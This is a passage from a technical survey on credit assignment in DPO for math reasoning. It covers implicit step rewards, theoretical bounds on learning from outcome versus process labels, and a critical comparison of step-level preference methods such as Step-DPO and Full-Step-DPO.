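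Tokens in an identical opening add the same terms to both sums and cancel exactly, as in the earlier pencil example. Once the responses differ by a single token, everything that follows has a different context and no longer cancels exactly. Suppose the chosen solution to the pencil problem is "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31":

| Rejected solution | Effect on its correct step |
|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 29" | The multiplication is identical in both solutions and cancels |
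| "12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 5 = 29" | The multiplication is correct but worded differently, so DPO pushes it down |
| "3 × 13 = 39, 39 − 5 = 34" | The subtraction is correct but comes after the mistake, so DPO pushes it down |

DPO weights every token in a response equally, but the gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. If the model gives "36" a probability of 0.99 after "3 × 12 =", the score of "36" hardly changes, while a word with a probability of 0.3 gets a gradient 70 times as large. DPO therefore acts mostly at points where the model had real alternatives. These points include both mistakes and choices of wording.

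Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-Controlled DPO* that many steps in a rejected solution are correct, because the error often comes late. A label on the whole response doesn't show which step went wrong, and GRPO with outcome labels has the same problem.

### What many solutions reveal together

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and its success depends heavily on one early step. It takes a good step with probability 4/7 and then succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise it takes a bad step and then succeeds only 10% of the time. The good step therefore appears in 91% of the correct solutions and 23% of the incorrect ones.

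If an answer checker pairs right solutions with wrong ones at random, 71% of the pairs favour the good step over the bad one and 2% favour the bad step. In the rest, both solutions take the same step. If the model always words a step the same way, those pairs have no net effect at that step, and training pushes the model towards the good step on average. So the labels contain information about the step even though none of them refers to it.

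Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q*, work out what the log-ratios would look like if training found the best policy. They treat each token as a separate decision. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is the text with that token added. (The same formulas hold for a whole step, because the log-ratios of its tokens add up.) Each state has a value, which measures how well the reference model would do by continuing from there. With an outcome reward $R$ that arrives only at the end, the value of an unfinished solution is

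$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{R/\beta} \mid s \right]$$

This is a kind of average of the final rewards in which high rewards count for more. It follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the probability of each complete response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. Adding up all the ways to complete a partial solution shows that the best policy writes it $e^{V(s)/\beta}/Z(x)$ times as often as the reference model does. Comparing this factor before and after one more token gives the token's log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general version, in which a token can also have a reward $r(s, a)$ of its own:

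$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token. With an outcome label, $r$ is zero until the solution ends, so the credit for every earlier token is the change in value.

Let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p$ from some point, the value there is $\beta \log(1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta})$. With β at 0.5, the example gives:

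| Point in the solution | Chance of success | Value | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.72 | |
| After the good step | 0.8 | 0.91 | +0.19 |
| After the bad step | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.47 |

Dividing a credit by β gives the log-ratio. The good step's probability therefore rises by a factor of $e^{0.19/0.5}$, or about 1.46, from 4/7 to 0.83, and the bad step's falls from 3/7 to 0.17.

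The remaining steps make up the difference between these credits and the final reward. A solution that takes the good step and gets the right answer earns another 0.09 from later steps, for a total of 0.28. One that takes the bad step and still gets the right answer earns 0.75 from later steps, for the same total. The outcome label determines only that total, while the split between steps depends on how often solutions with each step succeed.

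DPO doesn't necessarily recover a judge's opinion of each step, though. Moving some reward from a later step to an earlier one leaves the solution's total unchanged, so preferences between whole solutions stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues extend the original DPO paper's equivalence theorem to such shifts. In principle, DPO can therefore learn the best policy for any step-by-step reward, as long as both responses in a pair start from the same prompt and run to the end.

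The result assumes a perfectly trained, unrestricted policy and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if a right solution has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0, a judge prefers the right solution only 73% of the time. An answer checker always ranks it higher, so in practice the credits, like the margin, also depend on when training stops. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determine how close the learned credits come to the true ones.

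### Progress is different from soundness

A change in value measures progress, meaning how much a step raises or lowers the reference model's chance of getting the right answer. Progress doesn't always match soundness. Starting again from a 50% chance of success, suppose the model chooses a valid method that leads to algebra it often gets wrong. If its chance falls to 30%, the step's credit is −0.18. If the model instead takes an unjustified shortcut that happens to work on most problems of this type, and its chance rises to 70%, the credit is +0.13. A wrong step that the model always corrects gets a credit of zero.

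The credit also depends on the reference model. A stronger model might finish the difficult algebra easily, and the valid method would then receive positive credit.

Other ways of deriving step scores from outcomes measure the same thing. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on outcome labels and proves that, with ideal training, the verifier's score for a partial solution estimates the likelihood of reaching the right answer. It then marks a step as the first error if the score drops by more than a set proportion. In the examples above, this rule could catch the bad step, but it could also flag the valid method and would pass the unjustified shortcut.

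Rewarding progress is still a good way to get more right answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves this when progress is measured by the advantage, the change a step causes in a policy's expected outcome. The same policy is best whether training rewards the outcome or the advantages of any policy, even a poor one. On math problems, the advantages along a solution add up to its final reward minus the expected reward at the start, which is the same for every solution to the problem. Rewarding each step with the expected outcome instead of the change in it can lead to a worse policy, because a solution then gets credit for the same good prospects at every step.

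How much the difference between progress and soundness matters depends on the data. Lu and colleagues checked 87 solutions with correct answers to GSM8K and MATH problems and found errors in only 2 of their 369 steps. With data like that, most of the difficulty lies in the correct steps of solutions with wrong answers.

### How many labelled solutions it takes

The token-level formula doesn't show how much data training needs to get close to the best policy. The most optimistic result comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. It considers a fixed dataset of $n$ solutions with $H$ steps each, in which only the total reward of each solution is known. The learner fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the totals. For any new policy π, the paper proves that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

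$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi) \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average reward under the fitted step rewards, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The symbol ≲ omits constant factors. The error grows as a modest power of the number of steps, so the paper concludes that, up to such powers, learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than learning from process labels.

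Scores for whole responses can be enough to reveal which step went wrong, because different solutions pass through the same intermediate results. Suppose solutions can reach one such result by route A or B, then continue by route C or D. If A followed by C scores 0.9 and B followed by C scores 0.6, then A is worth 0.3 more than B. The same difference should appear between A followed by D and B followed by D. An error in the learned value of A can't be cancelled by an opposite error in the value of C alone, since A also appears with D.

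The theorem depends on the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$. For each state and action, there is a ratio of how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action to how often the policy that produced the data did so. $C(\pi)$ is the largest of these ratios. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, the data contain both equally often, and the new policy always takes the right one. If the state after each step doesn't depend on which option was taken, $C(\pi)$ is 2. The largest ratio for whole solutions is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

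Language models are in the second situation because their state includes everything written so far, so two solutions never reach the same state again once they have diverged. The paper extends its guarantee to DPO, but notes that when each action is a token, covering states and actions essentially means covering whole responses. According to the paper, the benefit is likely to be greater in areas such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same physical position. The guarantee for DPO also contains a factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is 7.4 when the maximum is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. An answer checker's labels imply an infinite reward difference, which makes the factor infinite and the guarantee uninformative.

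Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much data outcome labels require. If step rewards add up to the total, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ solutions with outcome labels, where $H$ is the number of steps. An earlier lower bound for step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ means roughly 20 times as many solutions for a 20-step problem, ignoring constants. The leading term is the same whether the outcome labels are preferences between solutions or numerical totals.

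Ren and Xie prove, however, that if a solution succeeds only when every step does, the number of labelled solutions needed can grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even when the coverage coefficient is at most 2. With 20 steps and fewer than about 262,000 labelled solutions, no method can guarantee an expected success rate within one eighth of the best policy's. A lock with 20 switches that opens only when all are in the right position presents the same difficulty. Nearly every attempt fails, and a failure doesn't show which switch was wrong. If someone marked each switch as right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

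*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds that online reinforcement learning can also need exponentially many reward checks. It studies a model that writes $N$ tokens with $k$ options for each, where only one response is right. The number of checks needed grows with 1/α, where α is the probability that the model produces the right response before training. This is manageable for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. If the model does no better than random guessing, α is $k^{-N}$, so with 10 options and 20 tokens, 1/α is $10^{20}$. A process reward that confirms after each token whether the response is right so far replaces 1/α with $Nk$, which is 200 in this example.

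They illustrate this with a synthetic task of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and the initial model gave the right response a probability below $10^{-12}$ in four of them. The average probability for those four was still zero after 4,000 training steps with outcome rewards, while process rewards raised it. The researchers also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500, sampling 64 solutions per problem. Post-training improved results on many problems, but neither model produced a right answer on the hardest ones. This comparison is weaker evidence for the barrier, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

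The theory assumes a linear model on fixed features and a single correct response to each prompt. Real mathematics problems have many correct solutions, which makes success less rare than in the worst case. The theory covers policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, but not DPO.

The next table sets the results side by side.

| Result | What it counts | Main condition | Cost of outcome labels |
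|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* | Labelled solutions in a fixed dataset | Step rewards add up, and the data cover each state and action | Polynomial in the number of steps |
| Ren and Xie, summed rewards | Labelled solutions in a fixed dataset | Step rewards add up, and the data cover the best policy's states and actions | One extra factor of the number of steps |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Labelled solutions in a fixed dataset | One failed step gives a total of zero | Exponential in the worst case |
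| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Reward checks during training | The initial model almost never finds the right response | Exponential in the worst case |

These results can all hold because they make different assumptions. An outcome reward can always be written as a sum of step rewards that are zero until the last step. The last reward then depends on all the earlier steps, so the state has to include the whole solution, and the coverage coefficient can become exponentially large. If the state leaves out the earlier steps, the coefficient can stay small, but the outcome reward can no longer be written as a sum of rewards for each state and step. Either way, a many-step problem can require exponentially many samples.

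The results also differ because the optimistic theorem concerns how many labelled solutions a learner needs, whereas Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe their barrier as computational rather than statistical. A learner could fit an accurate reward model from a reasonable number of labelled solutions and still have to check an enormous number of candidates to find one that scores well. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment described earlier is a small example of this gap, since the model recognized valid routes but couldn't generate any.

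Two papers from 2025 support this reading. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that, with outcome rewards alone, the number of reward evaluations has to grow in proportion to a coverage coefficient for whole sequences. This coefficient can reach $2^H$ for sequences of $H$ binary choices. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives an efficient algorithm for problems that satisfy a coverage condition, and its method also works with preferences. However, it proves that on some problems outcome feedback is exponentially worse than feedback after each step.

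DPO on mathematics usually falls between these extremes. Developers can only build pairs from problems that the model sometimes solves, so finding a right solution is not the main obstacle. But 30 sampled solutions of several hundred tokens will rarely share much exact text beyond their openings, so most of the evidence about a step has to come from the network treating similar steps in different solutions alike. This generalization can help, because a common misreading will appear in rejected solutions to many problems, while correct arithmetic appears in both chosen and rejected solutions and the updates to it partly cancel. It can also do harm by causing likelihood displacement. We can't tell from these theorems which effect is stronger in a real language model.

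### Evidence from trained models

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a Pythia-2.8B model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. Their main example is a post about a job interview. A correct summary states that the writer was offered a salary of 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position, then calculated the implicit reward of every token in both versions. The rewards changed noticeably at the wrong salary and job level, but little at the other tokens. The second error also stood out with the first already in the model's context.

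This shows that training on whole-response labels can produce token scores that respond to particular errors. Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. The example is easier than a mathematics problem because both errors contradict the post directly, so finding them doesn't require following a chain of reasoning. The labels also came from people comparing summaries, who could take any error into account, rather than from an answer checker.

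They also tested whether the token scores help during generation. Their formula implies that searching for the most likely response under a well-trained DPO policy amounts to searching for a high reward under the KL penalty. They used beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses and extends them in parallel. Keeping five partial summaries raised the model's win rate against the preferred summaries by 10–15% on 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, probably because the wider search exploited errors in the scores.

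Two mathematical examples from Lu and colleagues suggest that response-level labels can fail to reveal which step went wrong. In the first, a solution misreads "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4), when it should be 12 − 4. The second asks for the remainder when $8 \cdot 10^{18} + 1^{18}$ is divided by 9. The solution adds the three remainders 8, 1 and 1, although the first two should be multiplied. The token rewards of an ordinary DPO model did not highlight either mistake. When training also included pairs of solutions with a shared correct opening, the model's token rewards highlighted both.

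The extra pairs also had outcome labels, so their advantage may come from the shared opening, which removes correct steps from the comparison. But Lu and colleagues chose the two examples to illustrate their own method. The examples show that ordinary DPO can miss an error in mathematics, but not how often it does. The single summary supports the opposite conclusion, but it doesn't show how often that conclusion holds either.

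*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) turns the token-level idea into a general method. It trains an outcome reward model that scores a response by the log-ratio between two language models, as in DPO. Adding up the log-ratios over the tokens of one step gives a score for that step, so the same training also produces a process reward model. By the value formula, the running total after each step estimates how much the chance of success has changed since the start. In the example above, the total would be +0.19 after the good step and −0.47 after the bad one.

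These implicit process rewards outperformed the paper's baselines on MATH and took less work to develop. Training with a cross-entropy loss, which teaches the model to predict whether a single solution is right, gave an especially good balance between accuracy and resources used. Increasing the number of responses helped more than increasing the number of problems. This fits the argument about crossing solutions, since more attempts at one problem allow more comparisons between its steps. However, the paper found no gain from making the responses more diverse.

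The paper also reports that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no further improvement. This is weaker evidence against process labels than it seems, because Math-Shepherd labels a step by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer. Its labels therefore also measure progress, and add little that an outcome-trained model couldn't already learn. A person judging whether the step is valid might add something new. Success on MATH also doesn't establish that the lowest-scoring step is the wrong one, because a scorer can pick out good solutions without locating the errors in bad ones. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups the method with several others that avoid step labels, including one that derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

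*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures error location directly, though for a different kind of scorer. It trains language models as judges, rewarding them only for a correct final judgement, and then tests how often they identify the first wrong step. On tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions, this training raised average first-error accuracy by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, and by 2.5 points for one that doesn't. The gains were larger in mathematics. Checking each step helps a judge decide whether an answer is right, so rewarding correct final judgements can strengthen that checking without step labels.

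This is good evidence that response-level labels can teach a model something about individual steps. It doesn't carry over directly to DPO's implicit reward, which comes from token probabilities and involves no written check of the solution. The weaker results on agent tasks also suggest a limit for any method that looks for a faulty step. The paper attributes these results to failures caused by a missing action, too little evidence or unproductive exploration, where there may be no single wrong step to find.

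## Preference pairs built from single reasoning steps

Developers don't have to wait for training to work out which step went wrong, because they can build pairs that differ only from that step on. They take the correct steps at the start of a solution, add them to the prompt, and compare two ways of continuing. Apart from the longer prompt, the loss is the same as before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})} \right) \right]$$

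Here $s_{<k}$ stands for the correct steps before step $k$, $s_w$ is a correct next step, and $s_l$ is a wrong one. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applies this loss to single steps. Other methods let both continuations run to the final answer.

Suppose the shop in the pencil problem sells its unbroken pencils for 2 dollars each, and the question is how much it earns. The model writes "12 × 3 = 36, 36 + 5 = 41, 41 × 2 = 82", which goes wrong at the second step. Three kinds of pair are possible:

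| What the pair compares | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | The problem | "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31, 31 × 2 = 62" | "12 × 3 = 36, 36 + 5 = 41, 41 × 2 = 82" |
| Continuations | The problem and "12 × 3 = 36" | "36 − 5 = 31, 31 × 2 = 62" | "36 + 5 = 41, 41 × 2 = 82" |
| Next steps | The problem and "12 × 3 = 36" | "36 − 5 = 31" | "36 + 5 = 41" |

When DPO compares whole solutions, it pushes down the probability of two correct calculations, "12 × 3 = 36" and "41 × 2 = 82", along with that of the mistake. Comparing continuations avoids this for "12 × 3 = 36", and comparing next steps avoids it for both. Suppose the reference model gives the correct next step a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.20, and training changes these to 0.55 and 0.045. With β at 0.4, the margin is 0.84 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.36.

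The version with continuations has the same loss as ordinary DPO on two full solutions that share an opening, because the opening's terms cancel. Any advantage must therefore come from the choice of pairs.

Cutting both responses off after one step changes what the model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues' result about recovering step-by-step rewards requires both responses to be complete. A pair of single steps contains no information about what happens later, so the label has to reflect whether the step is worth taking.

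### Locating the first error

To build pairs for Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues prompted a model to number its steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. A person or GPT-4 then found the first wrong step in each solution, which became the rejected step. The model sampled new continuations from the correct steps before it. The researchers kept the continuations that reached the right answer and used the first step of one as the chosen step. Since a right answer can follow a wrong step, a person or GPT-4 could also filter out faulty chosen steps. This process produced about 10,000 pairs.

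In the fairest test of the method, DPO and Step-DPO each used 5,000 pairs. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.0% with DPO and to 55.8% with Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter version rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and to 64.1% with Step-DPO. Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on the small model and 1.6 on the large one, or about 40 and 80 of the 5,000 test problems.

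The small model reached 55.8% when it generated the chosen steps itself, compared with 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote them by correcting the mistakes. Lai and colleagues explain that GPT-4's wording is improbable under the small model, so its probability is hard to raise in training.

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) retested the method on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two models that Lai and colleagues had released gained 1.0 and 1.2 points on MATH, the same as in the original paper. Xu and colleagues trained the other two on the public Step-DPO pairs, and MATH accuracy rose by 0.7 points for one and fell by 0.8 for the other. The steps in those pairs probably came from different models, which would fit the result with GPT-4's corrections. On two harder test sets, the four models improved in two of eight cases, got worse in five and stayed the same in one. These test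 sets have only 385 and 272 problems, so small changes are weak evidence. Lai and colleagues had found gains of about 3 points with 72-billion-parameter models on a different set of competition problems.

### Generating errors from a chosen point

Step-Controlled DPO, from Lu and colleagues, starts instead with a solution that reached the right answer, cuts it at a random step, and has the model continue from there until it produces a wrong answer. To make errors more likely, they raise the sampling temperature to 1.1 and then by 0.05 per step, up to 1.4. The increase is gradual because a sudden jump to a high temperature produced garbled text. In each pair, the original continuation is chosen and the new one is rejected. Training mixes these pairs with ordinary pairs of whole solutions.

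This method needs only an answer checker and no judge. But the first error may come several steps after the cut, in which case the rejected text also includes the correct steps in between. Sampling at high temperatures may also produce mistakes the model rarely makes in normal use, so part of the training could go toward avoiding them.

Lu and colleagues compared Step-Controlled DPO with DPO on three models based on Mistral-7B, using the same total number of pairs for both methods, about 30,000 per model. On MATH, Step-Controlled DPO scored 2.0, 0.3 and 2.2 points higher. The last figure overstates its advantage, because DPO did better on that model with about 12,000 ordinary pairs (42.9%) than with 31,000 (41.1%). Compared with the better DPO run, the advantage was 0.4 points. For a 20-billion-parameter model, the advantage over DPO was 0.6 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K.

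### Scoring every step

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one. In Full-Step-DPO, a reward model scores each step from 0 to 1, and the scores set how strongly training acts on it. If step $i$ has score $r_i$, its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the chosen solution,} \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the rejected one}$$

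where γ sets how much influence the scores have. Training thus pushes hardest on the best steps of the chosen solution and the worst steps of the rejected one. In their experiments γ was 0.5, which makes the differences mild. If the steps of a rejected solution score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.26, 0.36 and 0.38. No step can get more than $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times the weight of another in the same solution.

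Because the weights in each solution add up to 1, the method doesn't quite become ordinary DPO when γ is 0, although Xu and colleagues state that it does. With γ at 0, each step of a ten-step solution gets a weight of 0.1, whereas ordinary DPO gives it a weight of 1. The method therefore also averages over steps, which is a form of length normalization and may account for some of its stability.

The step scores come entirely from final answers. Xu and colleagues label every step of a solution by whether that solution's final answer is correct, as Uesato and colleagues did for a reward model in 2022. Math-Shepherd instead samples completions from each step. Under Xu and colleagues' method, a correct opening is labeled 1 in solutions that succeed and 0 in those that later fail, so the reward model learns something like an average. Sampling more completions per step changed the resulting reward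 model's accuracy by only about one point when it was used to choose among 15 solutions.

Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO on MATH for all four models, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The two methods used the same problems, but Xu and colleagues built 16 pairs per problem from 32 sampled solutions, so they probably trained on many more pairs. They also trained the reward model from the fine-tuned Qwen2 model, which scored 53.9% on MATH. The two models that gained most from Full-Step-DPO started at 28.2% and 32.6%, so part of their improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

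The comparison with ordinary DPO is much weaker evidence for the value of step scores. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO reduced the Qwen2 model's accuracy from 53.9% to 20.0% on MATH and from 88.3% to 27.3% on GSM8K. Lai and colleagues had trained the same kind of model with DPO and seen a small improvement. A drop this large suggests a problem with the baseline's settings or data, such as the likelihood displacement described earlier.

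### Mixing levels

*MDPO* trains on three kinds of preference pair at once. The coarsest kind compares whole solutions by their final answers. For the middle kind, the model samples completions after each step of a wrong solution, and a step counts as unreliable if completions sampled after it are wrong more often than those sampled before it. The chosen continuation starts just before the unreliable step and reaches the right answer. For the finest kind, GPT-4 finds and corrects the first calculation error, and an answer checker confirms that the corrected solution ends in the right answer.

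The rule for unreliable steps is sensitive to chance. If a step leaves the success rate unchanged at 50%, and the model samples eight completions before it and eight after it, the error rate will appear to rise in 40% of cases.

On MATH, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 54.2% before training, 54.6% with DPO, 55.1% with Step-DPO and 56.5% with all three levels. These differences don't isolate the effect of the step pairs, because the method also changes the loss, replacing the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and dropping the reference model. The paper also doesn't state how much data the baselines received. Adding the levels one at a time on GSM8K raised the score by 0.8 points for whole-solution pairs, 0.7 for continuation pairs and 0.2 for calculation pairs, but the paper credits the continuation pairs with the largest contribution.

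The calculation pairs look more useful on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Training on them alone raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for Step-DPO. But the gain may reflect practice on similar problems, because some of the training problems were made the same way as GSM-HARD, by replacing the numbers in ordinary problems with harder ones.

### Search trees and advantages

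A tree of partial solutions can supply many step pairs. In Monte Carlo tree search, the model tries several next steps from each point, explores the promising ones further, and updates the estimated value of each step as results come in. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes *MCTS-DPO* as pairing high-value steps with low-value ones, using values that depend on the model's evaluations of its own work. *TPO* (2024) learns from a ranking of all the branches, which preserves more information than separate pairs, and adjusts each step's reward according to how similar the paired steps are.

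*CPL* (2024) argues that methods based on the first error may give more accurate preferences but explore too few of the possible solutions. It also argues that some choices matter far more than others, so instead of treating every step pair alike, it adds estimates of each step's advantage (how much the step changes the chance of success) to the DPO loss.

*GPO* (2025) proves that if the reference model generates both steps in pairs ranked by advantage, DPO has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. In the earlier example, the good step raised the chance of success from 50% to 80% and the bad step lowered it to 10%, so their advantages are +0.3 and −0.4. With β at 0.5, the weights are 1.82 and 0.45, and the good step's probability rises from 0.57 to 0.84. The best policy for the outcome reward itself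 gave the good step almost the same probability, 0.83.

The proof assumes preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the good step wins only 67% of the comparisons. If a program always prefers the step with the higher advantage, the margin becomes infinite again. The theorem also covers an idealized version of the method that *GPO* tested. In one comparison, the tested version beat ordinary DPO on all seven measures, by 1 to 7 points.

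### How much the comparisons show

The table gives MATH accuracy for the best-documented methods. It includes only comparisons within a single paper.

| Method and source | Model | Before | DPO | Step method | Equal numbers of pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | Yes |
| Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | Yes |
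| Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% | Yes |
| Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% | Yes |
| Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues | InternLM2-20B, fine-tuned | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% | Yes |
| Full-Step-DPO, Xu and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 53.9% | 20.0% | 55.4% | Not stated |
| Three levels, *MDPO* | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.5% | Not stated |

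With equal numbers of pairs, the advantage over DPO is 0.3 to 2.0 points. The standard error of a single MATH score near 55% is about 0.7 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance, although nearly all of them are in the same direction.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scores 49.6% on MATH according to Lai and colleagues, 52.9% in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) and 54.2% in *MDPO*. This 4.6-point spread, for the same model without further training, is larger than any of the credible gains in the table.

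Equal numbers of pairs also don't require equal computation. A next-step pair is much shorter than a pair of whole solutions, so training on it takes less computation. But Step-DPO needs GPT-4 to read the wrong solutions and the model to sample new continuations. None of these comparisons tests whether ordinary DPO would catch up if it used the same total computation on more problems or on another round of sampling, which had helped Pang and colleagues more than extra pairs did.

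*HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, but on weaker evidence. The method divides each response into a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the answer, and adds up a separate DPO loss for each part. In the best case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 90.1% on GSM8K, compared with 77.8% for DPO. But GPT-4.1 had rewritten both responses in every pair used for HiPO, while the DPO baseline used the original text. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. *HiPO* reports 60.1% on MATH-500 before training and 66.5% afterwards, whereas the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 75.5% on the full MATH test for the same model without this training. Most of the gain may come from learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts. With the same settings, a Llama model improved on GSM8K but dropped from 7.3% to 0.7% on a set of 2024 competition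 problems.

### Where the step labels come from

Methods that all compare steps can depend on very different judgements:

| Method | What identifies the rejected step | What identifies the chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | A person or GPT-4 finds the first error | A continuation reaches the right answer, with an optional check by a person or GPT-4 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | The continuation reaches a wrong answer | The original solution reached the right answer |
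| Full-Step-DPO | A low score from a reward model trained on final answers | A high score from the same reward model |
| *MDPO*, continuation pairs | Fewer completions succeed after the step | A continuation reaches the right answer |
| *MDPO*, calculation pairs | GPT-4 finds a calculation error | GPT-4 corrects it, and the final answer is right |
| *MCTS-DPO* | A low value based on the model's own evaluation | A high value based on the same evaluation |

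A person or a stronger model that reads a step adds information about its soundness that the final answer doesn't contain. In practice the judge is usually a stronger model, so the method partly transfers that model's knowledge to the model being trained. This makes the method less useful for training the strongest models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

Labels from completions are outcome labels averaged over many attempts. They locate a drop in the chance of success more precisely than one final answer can, but they measure progress toward the right answer rather than whether the reasoning is sound. A method's name doesn't establish where its labels come from. Mohsin and colleagues included a baseline called Step-DPO whose labels came from a reward model trained on whether sampled completions reached the right answer, with no person or GPT-4 looking for errors.

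Sampling completions can take a lot of compute. For 32 solutions of eight steps each, sampling eight completions per step means 2,048 completions for one problem. Full-Step-DPO avoids these completions, with little loss in the quality of its reward model.

It isn't clear that step pairs work because their steps are judged for soundness. Step-Controlled DPO uses only final answers, and its advantage over ordinary DPO is about as large as Step-DPO's. The shared opening may therefore account for much of the benefit of both methods. None of the experiments above tests this directly. Such a test would take the same openings and candidate steps, label the steps once by soundness and once by completions, and train a model on each set of labels.

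Studies of single-step preference pairs also measure success mainly by final answers. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims that step-aware preferences produce "more faithful and interpretable reasoning" than training on final answers alone, but higher accuracy on MATH doesn't establish that the reasoning is more faithful or interpretable. The survey also describes Pang and colleagues' method as penalizing incorrect intermediate steps, although their labels depended only on the final answer.

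### What counts as a step

*MDPO*, like Lai and colleagues, prompts the model to number its steps, which makes the boundaries easy to find but leaves the size of each step up to the model. Lu and colleagues use alternating passages of code and ordinary language as steps, and found that their method was not very effective for solutions written purely in code. If one step contains five calculations and the last is wrong, a step pair has the same credit problem as a whole-solution pair, on a smaller scale. Very short steps avoid this but are harder to judge, since a step like "let $n = 2k$" is neither right nor wrong until the solution uses it.

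For systems that act in an environment, a step can be an action. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes *CausalFlow*, which changes individual steps in a failed run to find those that caused the failure, then pairs each with a correction that has been shown to work. This tests each step's effect directly instead of relying on whether the step looks wrong.

Mistakes that the model later repairs cause more trouble. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem begins "3 × 12 = 35, no, 36", and then adds the 5 broken pencils when it should subtract them. A judge looking for the first error would reject "3 × 12 = 35", although the addition caused the wrong answer. Judging steps by their completions would instead reject the addition, because the model usually recovers from the slip. Rejecting the slip is reasonable if the goal is clean reasoning, but the pair targets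 the wrong step if the goal is more right answers.

When filtering their data, Lu and colleagues discarded any preferred solution containing words such as "error" or "apologies", so that they could treat every step in the remaining ones as correct. A model trained only on this data gets no examples of preferred solutions that include a mistake and its correction.

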